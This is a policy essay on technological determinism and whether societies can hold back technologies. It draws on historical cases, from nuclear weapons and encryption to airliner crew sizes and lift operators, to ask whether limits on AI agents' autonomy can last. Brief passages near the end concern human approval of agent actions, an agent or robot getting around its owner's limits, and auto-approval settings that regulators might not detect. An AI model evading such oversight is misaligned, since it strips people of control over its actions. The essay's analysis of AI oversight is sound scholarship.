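Barnett and colleagues think that civilization developed in the Americas much as it did in Europe. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they and the Spanish both had irrigated and terraced fields, cities laid out in grids around plazas, dyed cotton cloth, currency, monumental stone buildings and the number zero. Both also had monarchs, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient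 solution.

Some of these parallels are weaker than they look. Europeans got zero from India by way of the Arab world rather than inventing it independently. Other parallels depend on broad categories, which make it easier to find two societies that fit. "Currency", for example, covers both Spanish silver and the cacao beans that Aztecs spent at market.

Drago takes a counterexample from the same part of the world. The peoples of Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but they made no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Some historians explain this by their lack of draft animals. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow or handcart, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded cargo on the animals' backs. The llama example is weak evidence, since a pack animal may be the sensible choice on a steep mountain path. The lack of wheelbarrows is harder to explain, especially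 since the Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long.

Mesoamericans invented the wheel, which fits the claim that people invent a technology once they can. But they did not use it for the purpose that seems most obvious to us, which counts against any claim that inventing a technology determines how people use it.

Drago also describes inventions that people lost. Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders went nearly two thousand years without knowing how to make Roman concrete. A determinist can answer that clockwork and concrete came back, as wheeled transport eventually came to Mexico. Drago objects that this answer makes determinism unfalsifiable, because a determinist can say that any missing technology is still on its way.

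He is right about a version of the premise with no time limit. The premise becomes testable when it includes one, as in Barnett and colleagues' claim that technologies "routinely emerge soon after they become possible". To find out how often this happens, a historian would have to list the technologies that were possible at a given date and count how many appeared within, say, fifty years. Barnett and colleagues list successes and Drago lists failures, but neither gives a rate. Inventions that nobody made leave no trace, so a list drawn from the historical record will tend to make invention look more reliable than it was.

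Matthijs Maas, who writes as criticalmaas, argues in *No True Scotland* that nobody has found a principled reason to save the premise by excluding premodern cases. He considers several tests of a "real" technological civilisation, including monumental buildings, lasting art, the welfare of its people and the ability to survive shocks. He finds that each one either excludes societies that achieved a great deal or assumes the answer. Defining a civilisation as a society with stone monuments and a standing army, for example, guarantees that all civilisations have them. His examples include Cahokia, in North America, a complex and dominant hierarchical society without writing, and the cities of the Indus Valley, which had writing, trade and monuments but were much more egalitarian than the first states elsewhere. The Indus cities pose a problem for Barnett and colleagues, who extend their claim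 from technologies to social structures.

Maas takes most seriously the proposal to exclude all paths except those leading to the Industrial Revolution. He answers that historians still disagree about what caused it. If the cause was accessible coal, most earlier choices of technology were irrelevant, but if it was the printing press, a society needed the press and whatever the press depends on. Nobody can say which earlier technologies were necessary until historians settle that dispute.

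Maas makes a good case for using premodern evidence, but he grants that we may learn more from recent societies like our own. Isolation also limits what we can learn about AI from his examples. The Aztecs could do without carts partly because none of their neighbours had them, whereas a country that restricts AI agents today will have competitors that can see what it is giving up.

### What the steam-mill needed

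Marx wrote that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. According to Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, this remark launched the modern debate over technological determinism, a family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The definition combines a claim about how technology develops with a claim about its effects. A historian could believe that the printing press transformed Europe and also that printers, patrons and readers decided how it developed. The premise about prerequisites depends only on the claim about how technology develops.

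Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, defends that claim more cautiously than Barnett and colleagues do. He believed that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill, and nuclear power follows electricity, because technology advances along a single main path. Like Barnett and colleagues, he cited simultaneous invention as evidence. He also cited the absence of sudden leaps, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he thought that many scientists would be willing to predict the general state of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead, which would be strange if inventions arrived at random.

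Heilbroner gave two reasons for the sequence. People cannot apply knowledge they don't have, and they cannot build what their industries can't make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one required large iron cylinders cast with some precision. Even in the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder. Other trades also had to supply suitable parts, which took a long accumulation of capital and specialised skills.

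These reasons explain why a technology can't come early, but not why it couldn't come late or never. Heilbroner acknowledged this when he limited the sequence to societies interested in originating and applying productive technology, and he described his evidence as enough to make the idea plausible, not to prove it. In a later essay that Maas quotes, he added that technical change follows a more predictable path under capitalism, where an "economic force field" guides it, than it did in ancient China or Rome. On that account, the path is predictable because of how a society organises its economy, and societies have changed that before.

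Prerequisites also don't fix the order of technologies that don't depend on each other. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which people could have developed before the car so that it was ready when cars spread. Drago's example is solar and wind power, which governments and investors supported for years while they were too expensive to compete. He credits that support with making them competitive today. Dafoe is more doubtful that such steering usually works, because someone has to identify two viable paths before the market has picked one, and predict the consequences of each well enough to choose between them. He thinks people often exaggerate how different the world would be if an earlier generation had backed another technology.

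### Many ways to fly

Even if someone was bound to invent a technology, it might have taken a different form. Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying, at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner took these clusters of inventions as evidence that invention is not random, because related solutions appear together. But they are hard to reconcile with Barnett and colleagues' inference that there is often only one efficient solution. A society that wants to fly will probably find a way, and may then be able to choose among several kinds of aircraft.

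How people will use a technology can remain undecided even when two inventors arrive at the same design. Bell and Gray filed their telephone designs with the patent office on the same day, but that coincidence did not determine what people would do with telephones or who would run the networks. From 1893, subscribers to Budapest's Telefon Hírmondó listened to news and concerts by telephone. In Britain, the Post Office took over nearly the whole network in 1912, while private companies continued to run most of the American one.

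Heilbroner thought technology constrains how people work. A steam-powered factory needs workers to arrive at set hours, and a complicated production process needs supervisors. But the Soviet Union had much the same machinery as the capitalist countries under a different system of ownership, so he suggested that Marx should have said the steam-mill gives us the industrial manager. Gilfillan pointed out that Japan had women office workers who hardly used typewriters, although engineers sometimes credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices. Heilbroner recommended "soft determinism", a term he borrowed from William James, in which machines strongly influence society but don't determine its politics.

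Other writers gave technology a larger role. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote about *la technique*, his term for all the rational methods people use to be efficient, including ways of organising offices and governments as well as machines. He thought people still choose, but under pressure that leads them to adopt the efficient method. The political theorist Langdon Winner described technology as autonomous, though part of his worry was that nobody directs it. In his view, each invention has effects that its makers did not intend, and society drifts from one set of effects to the next. Winner also argued that nuclear power favours centralised and coercive institutions, while wind and solar power allow decentralised ones. That argument would have little point if people could not choose between these energy sources.

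In the 1980s, sociologists began to study inventions more closely. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker examined the bicycle in a 1984 article that helped found the approach known as the social construction of technology. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s was dangerous, which appealed to athletic young men who wanted to show off but deterred many women and older riders. These groups disagreed about what a good bicycle was, so manufacturers tried many designs at once. When inflatable tyres appeared, some people saw them as a cure for vibration, while sporting cyclists saw them as an ugly, unnecessary accessory until riders who used them began winning races. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the groups who use a design have to agree on what "working" means, so a design does not win simply because it works best.

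A determinist can accept this whole account and still point out that nearly everyone ended up riding the same kind of low bicycle, with a chain and inflatable tyres. Pinch and Bijker explain how people settled on that design, but one case cannot show how different the outcome might have been.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, took a position between the two, arguing that a technological system gains momentum as it grows. While it is young, investors, engineers and legislators can shape it fairly easily. Later, companies have invested in its equipment, workers have careers in it and other industries rely on it, so it shapes society more than society shapes it. This is related to the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what needs changing. If Hughes is right, it will be harder to require approval for an agent's actions once employers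 have reorganised their work around agents that act without approval.

### Waves and tides

Dafoe trained in a department where most people studied technology in the way Pinch and Bijker did. He recalls in the 80,000 Hours interview that his teachers treated determinism as a straw man, a term that critics used for a position nobody held. He thought it covered several views worth separating:

- **Technological politics:** people build their aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.
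- **Technological momentum:** a system becomes hard to change once people have invested in it, as American cities did when they spread out around the car.
- **Unintended consequences:** nobody chooses the outcome, because nobody foresees it.
- **Long-run direction:** over centuries, technologies become faster, stronger and more powerful, apparently regardless of what individuals want.

Only the idea that technology has a long-run direction gives much support to Barnett and colleagues' argument. If people can build their aims into a technology, those aims matter. A technology's momentum makes early decisions about it more important. Unintended consequences make the future hard to control, but they don't make it fixed.

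Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions tended to follow from their methods. Those who study meetings, workshops and individual inventors usually find people making choices, while those who compare civilisations over centuries usually find trends that no one chose. He thinks both can be right, and compares them to scientists studying water. Some show that wind makes ripples or that stones make waves, while another notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. Before anyone understood gravity, a link to the Moon would have sounded absurd, but it would have been a mistake to reject the pattern just because nobody could explain it yet.

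Dafoe explains the long-run pattern by military and economic competition, and calls his theory military–economic adaptationism. A group can live however it likes until it needs resources that others also want. If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, its rivals must eventually adopt the technology too or lose resources to that group. The competition need not involve fighting, because people anticipate it. Dafoe compares this to testing a wing in a wind tunnel, where engineers can discard a bad design without crashing an aeroplane.

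Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled for about 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Some gunsmiths went on making matchlocks, so Dafoe overstates the case when he says the Japanese lost the technology, but Japan did fall far behind in weapons. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return with more ships. Within about 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

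Dafoe also cites Hughes's account of British electricity. Britain kept small, local power systems, which arguably suited its tradition of local government, until they became too expensive and the country adopted a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, though Parliament had created the body that built the grid in 1926. Britain gave up its local systems because of their cost, without a foreign navy forcing it to.

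The Japanese case supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also shows how long a choice can last. Japan restricted firearms for roughly two centuries, helped by the sea around it. The policy ended because a stronger state arrived and wanted something from Japan, not simply because someone had invented a better gun. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, objected that fear of a French invasion does not shape how Britain plans its cities or housing today. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly and that the world now has much more culture in common, which may weaken the pressure. He added that a claim about falling behind an adversary can still influence governments.

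Claims that competition makes a technology's course unavoidable can be wrong even when events seem to confirm them. If a government removes limits on AI agents because it wrongly believes its rivals are about to, its rivals may remove theirs in response, making the original belief seem correct.

Dafoe's mechanism is a better foundation for inevitability than the tech tree, but it implies only that people will adopt what helps them compete, and what helps depends on who is competing and under what rules. A safety rule that adds 5% to every firm's costs puts none of them at a disadvantage against the others, but if only one country imposes it, business may move to neighbouring countries. So the mechanism alone doesn't establish that AI agents will become more autonomous. That depends on whether greater autonomy gives their users an advantage, and on whether competitors can be held to a common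 limit.

### From invention to permission

A technology has to be invented only once. If one laboratory builds an agent that can do an accountant's job alone, the agent exists, however many other laboratories failed or refused to try. But each bank, hospital and tax office must decide whether to let the agent act without approval, and each can later change its mind. The history of invention gives some reason to think someone will build such an agent, but it doesn't follow that everyone who has one will let it work alone.

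Barnett and colleagues partly accept this. They write that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" when a technology is very valuable, and say only that societies can't give it up entirely. A society could require a person to approve an agent's payments and still use AI agents. Dafoe takes competition very seriously, but he still treats autonomy as a decision people make when they deploy an agent. He thinks the degree of autonomy should depend on what is at stake and what the agent can control. Weapons would get much more human review than ordinary tasks, though he also worries about conflicts that move too fast for review.

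Barnett and colleagues argue that invention will lead to autonomy because there is an advantage in doing without people. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. That is a good reason to expect someone to build the robots and many people to buy them. But the owner of a robot that can clean a whole house alone may still tell it to stay out of the study and to ask before throwing anything away. These limits would make the robot slightly less convenient but keep most of its advantage. They would fail if the robot could get around them and act without the owner's permission.

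## Have societies held back technologies that worked?

Barnett and colleagues expect restraint to fail when it means giving up a lot. They argue that nobody can prevent the development of a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" and has no good substitute. An owner who makes a robot ask before throwing anything away gives up much less, just a little convenience.

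A single society that permanently gave up a technology with a decisive advantage would refute this premise, but only if people can tell in advance which technologies have one. Drago criticizes Barnett and colleagues for first claiming that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, then narrowing the claim to technologies with a decisive advantage. Whenever a society does without a technology, they can conclude that its advantage wasn't decisive. A fairer test is to judge each technology by what people knew about its advantages when they made their decision, and then look at what they did.

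### Four failures and two exceptions

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the true test, because nothing else comes close to their power. Many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread, but many more could have done so. Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), and most of those states gave up. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. The journalist Garrison Lovely recalls in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025) that many analysts in the 1960s and 1970s feared every country able to build the bomb would do so. He credits diplomacy, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with preventing this.

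A determinist can reply that many of these countries had a substitute in an ally with nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for defence. This is a fair reply, but it means that diplomacy can supply a substitute. Whether the nuclear case supports the premise also depends on what "withhold" means. Nuclear weapons still exist, but most states that considered acquiring them don't have them, and no state has used one in war since 1945.

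The other three cases are the printing press, industrial machinery and encryption. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored printers to control what people printed, but did not try to do without printing. They failed to stop the growth of Protestantism, though their success varied. Protestant books spread easily in Germany, where a printer in trouble could move to the next city, but Protestantism remained marginal in Spain and Italy, where inquisitions helped the censors.

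Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. Parliament passed the first of these laws in the 1770s and repealed the last in 1843, though Barnett and colleagues place the ban in the early nineteenth century. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and built the machines there from memory. In the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to read encrypted messages. That policy collapsed within about five years as encryption software spread over the internet. The programmer Phil Zimmermann, the best-known target of the export rules, spent three years under investigation, but prosecutors never charged him.

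Britain and the United States tried to keep spinning machines and strong encryption, respectively, from people abroad while continuing to use them at home. This is harder than regulating how a country's own businesses use a technology, because the people affected live abroad and have strong reasons to evade the rules. These cases are therefore better evidence about whether one country can keep AI agents from another than about whether it can limit what agents do at home.

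Barnett and colleagues also discuss two apparent exceptions. They say the United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power worked about as well for about the same price. They consider human cloning a more genuine exception, but argue that it would take decades or even centuries to give a country a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

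The explanation for nuclear power is convincing, although a society can also create substitutes, as Drago's example of solar and wind power shows. The explanation for cloning is weaker. A country might have to wait decades for cloned workers or soldiers, but a rich person who wanted a cloned child would wait nine months, and no one has yet produced one. In a related field, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court sent him to prison.

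### Abandoned, or just not worth building?

Maas offers a much longer list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. In a comment on his project, he put the number of candidate cases at about 160 but said that many needed further analysis. Some of the delays described in Verfassungsblog happened without anyone deciding to hold a technology back. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

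In other cases, governments chose to give up a technology, but not always a useful one. In May 1964, American engineers ran a nuclear ramjet engine for a cruise missile at full power, and the government cancelled the project about six weeks later. The missile would have spread radioactive material along its path, and by then the United States also had ballistic missiles that could do the same job. Maas also lists Project West Ford, in which the United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals. The needles worked for a while, but communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. In both cases officials had a worrying technology and a better alternative, which is what Barnett and colleagues would predict.

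The decline of early electric cars is harder to explain. In the 1900s they had about the same share of the American market as petrol cars. Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol engines were more masculine and wanted to go touring, but buyers who wanted to tour also had a practical reason to avoid electric cars, because the battery ran down after a short trip.

Historians have a similar disagreement about printing in the Ottoman Empire, where no press printed books in Turkish for Muslim readers until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. According to older accounts, the sultans banned printing. The historian Kathryn Schwartz found the evidence for a ban weak, and readers may have seen little need for printed books because skilled scribes were plentiful. The delay is one of the longest restraints on record only if it resulted from a ban rather than a lack of demand.

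A case counts as restraint only if someone could have built or used the technology, expected to gain from it, and held back or was stopped for reasons other than cost or performance. Recombinant DNA meets this test. In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Scientists largely complied until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them as the feared accidents failed to happen. Lovely, writing in The Guardian, correctly cites this as successful restraint, but the full pause lasted about seven months. Barnett and colleagues accept that delaying and regulating a technology may be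 possible. Biologists did both with recombinant DNA, and by 1978 they were using it to make human insulin.

How often restraint works is hard to judge because neither side has a representative sample. People remember the atomic bomb and the failures of arms control, while weapons that nobody built get little attention. Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that this leads us to underestimate restraint, especially because an abandoned technology can later look as if it would never have worked. Writing elsewhere as criticalmaas, he illustrates how evidence disappears with an example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushans built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning repeatedly burned them down and nothing remains. Surviving records can also lead us to overestimate restraint. Officials who cancel a failing project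 may prefer to say they acted on principle, and a researcher looking for examples of restraint will find those statements in the archives.

Some technologies also go unbuilt for years because nobody knows they are worth building. Lovely writes in The Guardian that enough computing power to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it. The absence of large language models in 2010 therefore did not show that society was holding them back.

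This ambiguity is smaller when a machine is already in use and people disagree only about whether someone should stay with it. The machine clearly exists, and an employer could save roughly the wages of the person beside it. Such cases are also closer to the choice about AI agents, which is more often about whether a person must approve what they do than about whether to have them.

### From three people in the cockpit to two

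People in the United States have argued about how many crew members an airliner needs for almost as long as airliners have existed. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives a detailed history. By the 1940s, two pilots usually flew domestic passenger aircraft, and a flight engineer joined them on some long routes to manage the engines and make repairs at remote airfields. After a series of accidents, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, held hearings in 1947. The pilots' and engineers' unions wanted a third crew member to help with traffic, radio and navigation. The airlines' trade association and most manufacturers disagreed, and airline representatives said that domestic flights no longer needed any of the work engineers had done. The unions won, and from 1948 every airliner certified for a take-off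 weight of more than 80,000 pounds had to carry a flight engineer.

The weight rule lasted 17 years. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced it with a test based on how much work the crew had to do, and approved the DC-9 for two pilots. It approved the Boeing 737 for two in 1967, but some airlines kept a third crew member. At United Airlines, federal arbitrators accepted that two pilots should eventually be enough but required a third on the 737 while the aircraft was new. In 1970 they extended this requirement for the length of the next union contract. Other arbitrators allowed two at Aloha Airlines, which flew in good weather and light air traffic, but required three at Wien, whose conditions were more like United's. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company tried to remove the third crew member, and a presidential board settled the dispute in the company's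 favour two years later. In 1981, 14 years after the FAA had approved the 737 for two pilots, two American airlines were still flying it with a crew of three.

The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, writes in *Aviation's Safeguard* that Boeing required three people in the cockpit of the first 737s, partly because of union policy. But according to the chronology by McLucas and colleagues, the aircraft was certified for two from the start, and labour agreements added the third. If the chronology is right, the union had more influence over staffing than its own account implies.

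The dispute reached President Reagan when ALPA challenged the FAA's decision to approve a new version of the DC-9 for two pilots. He appointed McLucas and two colleagues to examine the question. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that the agreement behind their appointment averted a pilots' walkout in March 1981. They held ten days of hearings, flew as observers and had independent experts review the data. The union said that a third crew member helped watch for other aircraft and eased the workload at busy times, and that automated systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted. Supporters of two-person crews answered that a third person with little to do could get bored and distract the others.

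McLucas and colleagues unanimously concluded that a crew of two pilots was safe and that safety did not justify adding a third member. They found that in 1980 two-person crews flew 42% of scheduled passenger departures, and the country's certificated airlines completed more than four million passenger flights without a fatal accident. They did not claim that smaller crews had caused the improvement in safety. They also noticed that doubts about whether two-person crews were as safe came from pilots used to flying with three, not from those used to flying with two. Airlines went on to fly the Boeing 757 and 767 with two pilots, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared as they retired older aircraft.

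Regulation and labour agreements kept the third crew member for years after many engineers considered the job unnecessary, but they did not keep it after flights without a third crew member had built up a long safety record. Even ALPA conceded at the hearings that airliners might one day not need a third person.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

The second pilot has lasted much longer. European rules require two pilots on commercial aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats and on all turbojets. The American rule also requires at least two on airliners, and ALPA's *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* urges the government to keep it. Aircraft can already do much of the flying. Airbus has flown an A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself, though FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* describes both pilots keeping their hands just above the controls.

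Manufacturers have been trying to change the rule for almost a decade. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to look into flights with one pilot, and Airbus expected the technology to be ready on some aircraft by 2025. The first step would leave one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other slept, so that long flights could carry fewer pilots.

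EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The results appear in Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed people in the industry and tested crews in A320 and A350 simulators. They asked whether a flight with one pilot resting could be as safe as one with two pilots working, and found several reasons to doubt it:

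- **Incapacitation:** a pilot notices that a colleague has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, and can also spot partial problems, such as sweating or illogical inputs. The sensors that the researchers examined were not accurate enough to replace a colleague.
- **Waking up:** a pilot's thinking may be impaired for up to 35 minutes after sleep. The simulator sessions did not find an effect on performance, but crews did find it hard to start working together again after an interrupted rest, and pilots thought it unrealistic to wait for a fixed recovery period in an emergency.
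- **Checking:** pilots normally catch each other's mistakes, and the researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this.
- **Toilet breaks:** the rest periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, while healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits to the toilet. The pilot flying could not leave the controls.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently show that the arrangement would be equally safe, though they did not prove that it would be more dangerous. They could not estimate how well some of the systems meant to help a lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details. Under European policy, that uncertainty counted against the change. If the law had allowed reduced crews until someone proved them unsafe, the same evidence might have led to the opposite result.

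The study also found little economic reason to hurry. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. They might save money if regulators allowed longer shifts for pilots who can sleep on board, but Rutten and colleagues saw no sign that regulators planned to. The advantage of needing fewer pilots therefore depends on rules about working hours as well as on what the aircraft can do.

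EASA responded by keeping two pilots and redirecting its rulemaking towards "smart cockpit" technology that would help both. The technology might one day justify smaller crews, but only after proving its worth on two-pilot flights. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* quotes the agency as saying that single-pilot airliners are "not foreseeable in the next decade". Pilots' unions welcomed the result, but ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warns that the pressure for smaller crews continues. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the American and European regulators have since agreed to speed up the integration of automated cockpit technology.

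Public opinion probably helps to keep pilots in the cockpit. In a poll cited by ALPA, a pilots' union, 81% of respondents said they would not be comfortable on an aircraft with no pilot. The union has an interest in that answer, and the question was about flying with no pilot rather than with only one. Still, an airline that wanted to remove a pilot would have to persuade its passengers as well as its regulator.

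Regulators can also take back permission to fly with fewer people. From 1984, the FAA gave exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two, according to aerokurier's *Single Pilot-Verbot für Cessna Citation-Modelle* (2026). It announced an end to them in September 2026. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) gives the FAA's reasons. A review had found incomplete training records, improper checks of pilots and falsified documents, and 13 of the 14 organisations holding one kind of exemption had lost it or failed to get it extended. Single-pilot flights in these jets also had about twice the accident rate of single-pilot flights in comparable Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. That comparison is between different aircraft, so it can't show how much a second pilot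 would have helped.

The withdrawal may not last. Less than a month later, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reported that the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to allow these flights, possibly by certifying modified aircraft for one pilot.

### Metro trains and lifts

Metro trains run on separate tracks and follow fixed routes, which makes them much easier to automate than aircraft. When London's Victoria line opened in 1968, its trains drove themselves between stations, while a person in the cab closed the doors and pressed the buttons to start the train. The line still has someone in every cab, although Lille, in France, has run a metro with no staff on its trains since 1983.

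Driverless trains and trains with drivers also run in the same cities. Paris opened line 14 without drivers in 1998 and finished converting line 1, its oldest, in 2012, but people still drive the trains on most of its other lines. Converting an old line is expensive because the operator has to install new signals and buy or adapt trains. In Paris, the operator also put doors along the platform edges to keep passengers off the tracks, negotiated with the unions and offered drivers other work. In London, narrow tunnels and curved platforms make conversion even harder. A city that builds a new line can include the equipment from the start, as Copenhagen did in 2002. The difficulty of converting old lines explains much of why some lines are driverless and others aren't, without any law against driverless trains.

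Unions can also help keep staff on trains. In 2005 New York's transit authority tried to run L line trains with a driver but no conductor, and an arbitrator ruled that this broke its contract with the union. Lines with staff on board remain common because removing the staff saves little compared with the cost of conversion, and because each driver already carries many passengers.

Push-button lifts were available to passengers in the 1890s, but people kept human operators for decades before removing nearly all of them. Most early push-button models answered one call at a time, which was good enough for a small block of flats but not for an office tower when hundreds of people arrived at nine in the morning. Operators and dispatchers coordinated the lifts in large buildings until around 1950, when manufacturers began selling automatic systems that could do so. So in the buildings that employed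 the most operators, a fully capable replacement had been available for less time than the 1890s date suggests.

Passengers also slowed the change, because many disliked getting into a lift without an operator. Manufacturers tried to reassure them with emergency telephones, stop buttons and recorded voices. In September 1945, about 15,000 lift operators and other building workers went on strike in New York, leaving offices throughout the city hard to reach. The strike gave building owners another reason to want lifts that did not need operators. Pilots had more success with strikes and strike threats, because airlines needed the agreement of regulators or arbitrators to change a crew, while landlords could order new lifts on their own.

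Within a few decades, the job of lift operator had almost vanished. Of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census, the economist James Bessen found that it was the only one whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. A few operators remained for special reasons. In 2018 New York's transit authority planned to remove attendants from the lifts at several deep subway stations, but dropped the plan after the union objected.

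### The cases compared

The table compares these cases on the conditions in the second premise. It also covers how easily others can detect violations and how many suppliers there are, since both affect whether a limit can hold. The descriptions of advantages and detection are rough judgements. For the last four cases, the advantage is what an operator gains by removing a person, and the substitute is to keep employing one.

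| Case | Substitute | Size and speed of advantage | Detecting violations | Suppliers | Duration of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | An ally's weapons, for some states | Very large, immediate | Fairly easy | A few states | Decades for most would-be owners; failed for nine states |
| Printing under Catholic monarchies | Manuscripts, much slower | Large, within years | Hard across borders | Many printers | Brief in some places, generations in others |
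| British machinery exports | Hand production | Large, within years | Hard | Many firms and skilled workers | About 70 years in law, with early leaks |
| Strong encryption in the 1990s | Weaker encryption | Large for users, immediate | Very hard | Anyone with a copy | About five years |
| New nuclear power in the US | Coal, gas, hydroelectricity | Moderate, slow | Very easy | Few | No new construction approvals from 1978 to 2012 |
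| Human cloning | Other fertility treatment, for most people | Slow for states, quicker for individuals | Moderate | Few specialists | Since the 1990s |
| Recombinant DNA | Few | Large, within years | Moderate | Few laboratories at first | About seven months, then regulation |
| Third airliner crew member | Three-person crew | One salary per flight, immediate | Very easy | Few manufacturers | 17 years under the weight rule; longer under labour agreements |
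| Second airliner pilot | Two-person crew | Uncertain under present rules | Easy on airliners | Few manufacturers | Still in place |
| Metro drivers | Staffed trains | Modest, slow on old lines | Very easy | Few | Over 40 years on some lines, mostly by local choice |
| Lift operators | Staffed lifts | Moderate, quick after installation | Very easy | Several manufacturers | Up to about 60 years, partly for technical reasons |

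The table somewhat supports the premise. It contains no clear case of a whole society permanently giving up a technology that offered a large, quick advantage and had no substitute. Recombinant DNA comes closest to meeting those conditions, and biologists held it back for only a few months. The longest restraints were mostly on technologies that had a slow payoff, a decent substitute or a smaller advantage than it seemed.

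But in all the cases where people argued over keeping a human operator, the society could use the machine and keep the person too. Airlines could fly jets with a second pilot, for example, whereas the second premise is about giving up a technology. A society that keeps the operator gives up only the advantages of the unstaffed version over the staffed one. A government that limits the autonomy of AI agents gives up something similar, provided that supervised agents remain a good substitute for agents working alone.

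### How AI agents compare

For many tasks today, agents that need human approval are a good substitute for agents that act alone. An agent that drafts a contract in ten minutes and waits an hour for a lawyer to approve it is still much faster than a lawyer working alone. Agents that need approval are a worse substitute when a company wants thousands of them to work through the night, since it would need many people to approve their actions. The comparison with the second pilot also becomes weaker, because one extra salary adds little to the cost of a long flight, while the cost of human approval grows with every action the agents take.

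AI agents lack several other features that have made restraint easier. Maas observes in Verfassungsblog that people have more readily abandoned technologies with a long, uncertain path to a payoff, nothing useful to sell along the way, and a single institution in charge. AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it. A business can also give an agent more autonomy by changing a setting, whereas a metro operator had to rebuild its platforms.

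Violations would also be hard to detect. Passengers, ground staff and air traffic controllers may notice if an airliner leaves with one pilot. But if a company tells a regulator that a person approves its agent's payments, when an employee has set the agent to approve them automatically, an outsider may find out only by inspecting the logs. The Citation exemptions suggest that even aviation regulators can struggle to check compliance when it depends on records that other people keep.

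The number of suppliers depends on which part of the industry a government wants to regulate. Lovely argues in The Guardian that a few companies control the supply of advanced chips, and that governments could set rules for training runs costing more than $100 million without affecting smaller developers. In that respect, frontier AI resembles aircraft manufacturing. But those rules would govern who builds the largest models, while many more businesses and individuals decide whether to let an agent act alone. Open-weight models are more like encryption, because anyone with a copy can remove the limits.

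Aviation also has regulators that must approve changes like this in advance, which most uses of AI agents lack. Before Airbus can remove a pilot, it has to satisfy a regulator that the change is at least as safe, and EASA could refuse because the evidence was incomplete. Anthropic didn't need a regulator's permission to drop manual approval as Claude Code's default.

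## Does competition force autonomy upward?

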